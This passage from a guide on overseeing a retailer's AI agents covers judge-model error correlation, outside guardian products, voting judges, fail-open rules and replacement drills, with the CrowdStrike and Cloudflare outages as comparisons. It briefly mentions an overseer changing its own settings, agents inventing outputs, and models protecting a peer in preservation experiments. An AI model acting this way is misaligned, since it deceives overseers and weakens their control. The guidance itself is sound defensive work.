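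*r* = (176 × 6 − 14 × 4) / √(190 × 10 × 180 × 20) = 0.38

The error consistency of the same results is (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.36. The two measures are often close, but only *r* belongs in the formula for joint failures.

This estimate depends on only ten failures by the orchestrator. *r* would be 0.31 with one fewer joint failure and 0.46 with one more. The judge's true miss rate on the orchestrator's mistakes could plausibly be from 31% to 83%, so between 16 and 42 harmful requests in 1,000 could get past both. To reduce the uncertainty to about ten percentage points either way, the retailer would need around 92 orchestrator failures, which would take about 1,850 harmful cases to collect. If the orchestrator improved and wrongly approved only 1% of harmful cases, the retailer would need about 9,200 of them.

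Using more difficult cases would produce more failures, but it would also change the correlation. Suppose neither system ever fails on the easy half of the cases. On the hard half, the orchestrator fails 10% of the time and the judge 20%, independently of each other. The overall error rates are 5% and 10%, as before, but the correlation is about 0.08 because all the failures fall in the same half.

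The retailer should therefore look at joint failures by type. If most involve forged delivery records, direct access to the courier's data will probably help more than another model. If most involve one ambiguous clause in the returns policy, rewriting the clause may be enough.

A test based only on past incidents would probably make the judge look more independent than it is, because those incidents leave out the mistakes that both systems missed and nobody noticed. Adding invented cases helps correct this, provided their writers don't know which cases either system finds hard.

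Live review is a partial check, because it directly measures the judge's miss rate on mistakes the orchestrator really made. In the earlier example, that rate was about 14%, which would imply a correlation of only 0.03. If the retailer found a miss rate of 60% in the test and 14% in live use, it would have to find out why. The test might contain too many forged records, or the records that misled the two models might also have misled the human reviewers, who then didn't count those cases as harmful.

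### A judge from outside the platform

Companies that sell agent platforms increasingly supply guardian agents with them. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a summary of Gartner's guide, makes the case for a separate layer of oversight. According to Gartner, a platform vendor's safeguards don't extend beyond its own systems, so a company with agents on several platforms needs something that can apply one policy to all of them. Astrix, a security vendor, adds that an independent product avoids dependence on one supplier. Cato Networks, which the guide lists as a vendor, reads the guide as advice to prioritize products that are independent of the agent platform. Both companies have a commercial interest in this advice.

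The argument is convincing for a company that uses several platforms, but it is mainly about coverage. An outside product could monitor every agent in the company and still run on the same model as the orchestrator. Separate management is useful because a platform vendor has little incentive to publicise faults in its own agents, but the product's errors might be just as correlated with the orchestrator's. Before buying such a product, the retailer should ask which model it uses, where its evidence comes from and who can change its criteria.

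The cost depends on how many decisions the judge assesses and how many it flags. If each assessment cost a penny, assessing 10,000 decisions a day would cost £36,500 a year. If the outside judge had a false alarm rate of 2% instead of 1%, it would raise about 100 more false flags a day, which would take up more of reviewers' time.

To check a refund properly, an outside judge also has to read the retailer's orders, delivery records and refund histories, which may be in several systems. Sharing them gives another company access to customers' details and gives attackers another target. Sending fewer fields would reduce the risk, but could leave out the fact that reveals a false claim.

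If the platform vendor controls that access, the outside judge may receive an incomplete record. Wijk and colleagues could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems and had to request it. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially expanded and revised their report during their visits. The retailer should therefore have an outside judge collect records directly from the courier and the bank where possible.

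The outside judge may also be worse at the job. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. At the retailer, a weaker judge might object to sound decisions as well as accept bad ones.

A weaker judge can still be the better choice if its mistakes overlap less with the orchestrator's. Suppose the platform's judge misses 10% of harmful decisions and its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the orchestrator's. About 31 harmful requests in 1,000 get past both, as calculated above. With an outside judge that misses 20% but has a correlation of 0.1, only 19 would get past both. If the outside judge's correlation were also 0.4, the number would be 45. With these miss rates, the outside judge is better only if its correlation is below about 0.24.

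The retailer can test this before signing a contract by running both judges on the same labelled cases. For each judge, it can count the false alarms and the harmful requests that would get past both the orchestrator and that judge, then compare the results. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each model-judge pair against known answers. Both judges could then assess live decisions for a month, with only the existing judge's verdicts taking effect.

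Gartner's argument about coverage applies less to the retailer, because all of its agents run on one platform. Its cheapest improvements are probably to get delivery and payment records directly from the courier and the bank, and to put the finance department in charge of the judge's criteria. Those changes would separate the judge's evidence and management from the agents' without giving another company access to customers' data. An outside judge would be worth the extra cost if the tests showed that the existing one still missed many of the orchestrator's mistakes.

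## Limiting dependence on one trusted overseer

The retailer now has one orchestrator, one judge and one enforcement point, and all 40 workers depend on them. An attacker could take control of one of these overseers. An overseer could also make the same mistake everywhere, stop working, or work well for so long that people stop checking it.

### Four dangers of concentration

An attacker who compromises an overseer can do anything it can do, which for the orchestrator includes using every worker's permissions. Warning signs include requests for credentials at odd hours, attempts by the overseer to change its own settings, and refunds that appear on the bank statement but not in the log.

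An orchestrator that misreads a clause of the returns policy can cause every worker it oversees to make the same error, even without an attacker. Forty employees would probably not all misread the clause, so a customer who complained might reach someone who had read it correctly. Workers that rely on a single overseer all apply the same reading, so there is no disagreement for anyone to notice. The most likely sign of the error is the same complaint about many workers at once, especially after an update.

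An overseer can become unavailable because its supplier has an outage or because its own agents overload it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a system in which a small orchestration flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and pass vague subtasks back and forth until they strain the system's resources. Some agents then invent outputs, and others accept them as true. An attacker can cause similar overload by sending requests designed to use up computing time. Longer delays, growing queues and more tool calls per customer request are warning signs of overload.

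Excessive trust is harder to notice because it looks like success. The retailer's reviewers read 200 unflagged decisions a day and find a harmful one about every 50 days. If the retailer cut the sample to 20 after a year with few problems, they would find one about every 500 days. The number of known mistakes would fall by 90% even though the judge had not improved, and the lower number might seem to justify another cut. Other signs of excessive trust are approvals that take only seconds, months without an overruled decision, and staff who no longer know how to do the work.

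### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed computers around the world.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Channel Dive, a trade publication, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

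CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule introduced that February. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. This caused no trouble at first because every early rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific match in that field. When Falcon looked for the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed, which also crashed Windows.

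CrowdStrike's checks missed the fault because they were built on the assumptions behind it. The Content Validator, which approved each file before release, also expected 21 inputs. The 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the last field. The rules released in March and April did too, so their success was not evidence that the field worked.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says the company released the file because of the tests in March, the earlier successes and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The company already released new versions of Falcon's code in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It didn't release these smaller files in stages or give customers the same control over them.

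CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't stay online long enough to download the correction. People had to repair many machines by hand, and some needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July. Meanwhile, criminals distributed malicious software disguised as repair tools and a recovery manual.

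Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies run software in the kernel. There it can observe the whole system, start before most malware and resist attempts to disable it, and it may also run faster. But kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary application. Microsoft recommends keeping only a minimal component in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions, and putting the rest where it can recover from a crash. The retailer can similarly keep the enforcement point small and run the judge separately, so that a fault in the judge can't crash the payment system.

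CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, given customers more control and hired two outside companies to review its code. Microsoft (2024) announced that security companies in its partnership programme would have to release all updates gradually. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a private preview of tools for running security products outside the kernel.

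According to Channel Dive, that move is at an early stage and could take years. Outside the kernel, a security product may learn about a malicious program only after it has started, and malware can disable the product more easily. The consultant Jeff Tang says the product is then "on the same level as the thing you're trying to monitor". AI overseers involve a similar trade-off, since protections that make an overseer harder for attackers to disable can also make it harder for its owner to repair.

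### Where the comparison breaks down

Falcon crashed because of a memory error that any affected computer would have hit, not because it misjudged a threat. An AI overseer can keep running while it gets some cases wrong and others right. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes partly because crashes are obvious, whereas the retailer would need about 13 days to detect a small fall in escalations.

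Staged releases therefore offer less protection against a faulty AI overseer. If the retailer tried a new criterion on 5% of decisions for an hour, the trial would cover 21 decisions. About five refunds would be enough to reveal a criterion that blocked every refund, but the whole trial would almost certainly not reveal one that let through an extra harmful decision in every thousand.

Recovery also differs, because the retailer can replace a hosted overseer without visiting any machines but can't retrieve the addresses the old one disclosed. The scale is smaller because the retailer's orchestrator serves one company. An AI overseer could cause an outage on CrowdStrike's scale only if many companies depended on the same product or hosted model.

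A later outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, is a closer comparison in one respect because it involved a machine-learning model, which scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file the model used. This pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 entries, and the software that reads it failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

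The bad file affected customers differently depending on which version of Cloudflare's software they used. In the newer version, the overseer became unavailable and visitors got error pages. In the older one, it gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real people.

Cloudflare's staff initially suspected an attack. The system generated the file every five minutes, sometimes from a part of the database that hadn't yet changed, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Most users also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page depended on a service that had failed too.

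### Central and distributed designs

Despite these dangers, a central overseer has advantages. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu of the software vendor meshIQ argues that the first thing a company loses as it grows from ten agents to a thousand is confidence that its rules apply consistently. He recommends a single set of policies and decision rules for every agent framework, with a separate connector for each. He warns that some frameworks may have no reliable point for intercepting an action before it happens. His account is based on his experience as an engineer rather than on measurements.

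A central overseer can also detect patterns across several agents, such as five agents each refunding £90 to the same customer. It can also change a rule everywhere within minutes. Cloudflare updated its bot file often because attackers change tactics quickly, but the same speed helped a bad file spread across its network.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One central overseer | Applies one policy and has a view across all agents | A compromise, error or outage affects every agent |
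| Several specialised overseers | Each needs fewer permissions, and a fault stays in one area | They can miss harm that crosses areas, and their policies can diverge |
| Redundant overseers that vote | The system can survive one failure or mistake | Errors they share still get through, and each decision costs more |
| Ordinary software with fixed limits | Persuasive text can't change the result | It can't assess unforeseen cases, and a bad rule is wrong everywhere |

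Specialised overseers need a shared record to catch some kinds of fraud. Without it, an overseer handling customers' accounts and another handling refunds could not connect a change of bank details with the refund that followed.

In *Meta-Governance of Autonomous AI Agents*, Joshi, Shukla and colleagues (2026) propose a system of 16 specialised governance agents, grouped under safety, alignment, governance and security. They report that in their own simulations it detected over 97% of attacks across five categories and maintained more than 99% policy compliance with up to 1,000 agents. These simulated results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a working company.

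The retailer should set fixed limits first because they don't fail in the same ways as a language model. One orchestrator and one judge can work within those limits, and the retailer can add a second judge for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### A central policy with several monitors

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both "a centralised policy decision point for each request" and "multiple independent monitoring systems". These recommendations are compatible because the decision point applies the company's policy before an action goes ahead, and the monitors check afterwards whether the agents' reports match the system logs.

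The guidance doesn't explain how to combine them, but the retailer could use its enforcement point as the decision point and add three monitors. One compares the log with the bank statement, another with the courier's records, and the third compares a sample of decisions with the written specification. Each runs under its own account and can alert the on-call deputy directly. None can permit an action or change the policy, so a compromised monitor could raise false alarms or fail to send alerts but couldn't move money.

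The retailer could also run three copies of the central policy's enforcement point, so that payments continue if one fails. The copies would have to share running totals, because otherwise a £200 limit per customer could become £600. Extra copies don't protect against a faulty policy, since all three would load it. The retailer should therefore give a new policy to one copy first and compare its decisions with those of the other two.

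### Two judges and a vote

Suppose the retailer has two judges, each with a miss rate *m* of 10% and a false alarm rate *f* of 1%, and their errors are independent. If either judge can block a decision, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it:

miss rate = *m*² = 1%

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)² ≈ 2%

If both judges must agree to block, a harmful decision gets through when either one misses it:

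miss rate = 1 − (1 − *m*)² = 19%

false alarm rate = *f*² = 0.01%

The table applies these rates to the 10 harmful and 9,990 acceptable decisions assumed earlier for an average day. It also includes a majority vote among three such judges.

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful decisions missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Either of two can block | 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 199 |
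| Both of two must block | 19% | 0.01% | 1.9 | 1 |
| Two of three must block | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.28 | 3 |

Letting either judge block a decision adds about 99 false alarms a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about five and a half hours for every additional harmful decision caught. That much review could be worthwhile for decisions about customers' addresses, but not for £30 refunds.

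The majority vote improves on a single judge in both respects, but it triples the number of assessments, and the improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. A correlation of 0.4 between even two judges' mistakes would raise the miss rate under the either-can-block rule from 1% to 4.6%.

The rule also determines what an attacker gains by compromising one judge. If either judge can block, the attacker can stop the retailer's business but can't get a harmful decision through without fooling the other judge. If both must block, the attacker can let every harmful decision through. Under the majority rule, the attacker needs to control two judges to be sure of either result.

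### When the overseer is unavailable

When a check is unavailable, actions proceed without it if it fails open and stop if it fails closed. A judge with 99.9% availability is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. The retailer takes 3.65 million actions a year, so about 3,650 of them would go unchecked if the judge failed open, or wait if it failed closed.

Failing open seems fairly safe if outages happen at random. About four of those 3,650 actions would be harmful, whereas the judge misses about 365 harmful decisions a year while it is working. But an attacker could overload the judge, or notice that it is down, and send fraudulent claims at that moment. Any action that proceeds without the judge therefore needs a firm limit.

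Failing closed can cause delays that outlast the outage. If all the year's downtime came at once, 3,650 actions would be waiting when the judge returned. If the judge handled 20 decisions a minute while about seven new ones arrived, it would need more than four and a half hours to clear the backlog. After Cloudflare restored its bot file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed its dashboard.

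Each additional component that an action depends on increases the number of held actions. If the orchestrator, judge and enforcement point each had 99.9% availability and failed independently, about 10,900 actions a year would be held. A backup judge would reduce the number held because of judge outages from 3,650 to about four, but only if the two judges failed independently. Two judges that use the same supplier's service could easily fail together.

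Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, about the company's work to prevent such outages, describes a third option, "fail stale", which means using the last configuration known to work. If there isn't one, Cloudflare chooses between failing open and failing closed based on whether reduced service is better than none. The retailer could do this with the judge's criteria, using yesterday's version if today's won't load. It shouldn't reuse old decisions to permit individual actions, because an attacker exploited such a decision in the agencies' customer-support scenario.

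The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and that systems keep some functions running when others fail. The retailer can follow both by setting a rule for each kind of action.

| Action | What happens if the judge is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Refund up to £20 | Proceeds until such refunds total £1,000 |
| Refund from £20 to £100 | Waits, then goes to a person after two hours |
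| Refund above £100 | Goes to the finance approver without the judge's opinion |
| Pausing a worker | Proceeds, and the judge reviews it later |
| Changing a price | Stops, and the current price remains |
| Disclosing or changing customers' details | Stops until the judge returns |

An attacker who disabled the judge could therefore take at most £1,000 in small refunds. If the enforcement point is unavailable, all of these actions stop, because nothing else can enforce the limit.

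### Whether every overseer needs another

If the orchestrator needs a judge because it can make mistakes, the judge would seem to need its own overseer for the same reason, and so on. Adding more models doesn't solve this. Suppose forged records make 5% of harmful decisions look acceptable to any model, and each judge independently misses 5.3% of the rest. One judge then misses about 10% of harmful decisions. If any judge can block a decision, a second judge reduces the miss rate to about 5.3% and a third to about 5.0%. Further judges would add false alarms but hardly any protection.

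The objection is weaker if each added overseer has less power than the one it checks. The orchestrator can cause a payment, the judge can only delay one, and a monitor can only send an alert. A failed monitor does no direct damage, although it may let damage from another source continue. The retailer can stop adding overseers when it can tolerate the harm from a remaining failure, but it still needs a way to detect and limit that harm.

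One reply is that the chain can end in fixed software limits. If the retailer caps refunds made without human approval at £30,000 a day, it can't lose more than that on them in a day, even if the orchestrator and judge both fail. The cap needs no other model to supervise it. However, it doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the orchestrator refuses, and ordinary software can also contain mistakes, as CrowdStrike's Content Validator did. Fixed limits can cause failures too. Cloudflare's outage began when a file exceeded one. People still have to test the cap, including what happens when the system reaches it, but this is much easier than testing a language model's judgement because they can check it at £29,999, £30,000 and £30,001.

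Another reply is that the chain can end in random human audits. Ordinary software chooses the cases after the decisions are made, so the overseer can't know which ones people will read. If 1% of all decisions became harmful, a daily sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one on the first day. At 0.1%, the chance would be only 18%. If people found no harmful decisions in 15 days of samples, or 3,000 cases, the retailer could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

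This assumes that the auditors recognise a harmful decision when they read one. Audits are good at exposing widespread failures but poor at finding a rare disaster. The auditors could also be careless or dishonest. Companies already manage this risk in their human staff by rotating them and hiring outside auditors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful permissions.

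The agencies recommend redundant agents that validate one another's outputs, but mutual checks are a weaker way to end the chain of oversight because two overseers that check each other can both be wrong. Their disagreements are an easy way to find cases for people to review, but their agreement doesn't prove that a decision is sound. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful decisions and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 18% of those decisions and both miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they will disagree about only 11% and both miss 4.6%. One overseer might also protect the other, as some models did in the peer-preservation experiments.

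The retailer's chain of oversight can end in a fixed limit where that limit caps the harm, but otherwise it has to end with people who review cases and have the authority to stop the system.

### A drill for replacing a failed overseer

The retailer already rehearses stopping its orchestrator. A replacement drill tests whether the business can continue afterwards and whether people still know how to work without the overseer.

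Cloudflare's experience suggests preparing backup access. The company protects its systems with its own security products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they need to fix it. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and their tools were limited. Cloudflare says it has now created backup access routes for 18 key services. After exercises with small teams, it held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

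Before its first drill, the retailer needs emergency accounts that work without the orchestrator, the judge or the usual login system. It also needs a simple program that can send routine requests to workers by fixed rules, and a tested replacement orchestrator with its own credentials and baseline.

The right replacement depends on what went wrong. After an outage at the model's supplier, the retailer needs an orchestrator that runs on another supplier's model. If a recent update caused a uniform error, the previous version may be enough. After a compromise, the retailer shouldn't copy the old orchestrator's memory, which may still contain the attacker's instructions.

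A drill could run as follows:

1. The operations manager chooses a quiet period without telling the team in advance, starts a timer and stops the orchestrator.
2. The on-call deputy checks that the old credentials no longer work and that no worker is still acting on them.
3. The simple routing program takes over routine requests, and staff handle the rest.
4. Staff compare unfinished tasks with the payment system's own records, so that nobody receives a refund twice.
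5. An engineer loads the signed replacement and starts it on the test tasks.
6. The operations manager and deputy approve the restart, and the replacement takes on real work in the same stages as a new orchestrator.
7. The team clears the backlog gradually, starting with the oldest requests.

In a four-hour drill, the agents would normally take about 1,670 actions. If routine routing covered 70% of them, people would have to handle the other 500 or so. At three minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, so the retailer would need six or seven trained people throughout the drill. With only two, about 340 actions would still be waiting at the end.

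The retailer should record how long each step took, how many requests it lost or paid twice, and which tasks nobody knew how to do. It should also vary the drills. In one, the old orchestrator could appear to recover for five minutes and then fail again, as Cloudflare's network did. In another, staff could receive a message offering a fake recovery tool, like those that criminals distributed after the CrowdStrike outage. In a real outage, installing such a tool would give a stranger access while the company's usual checks were down.
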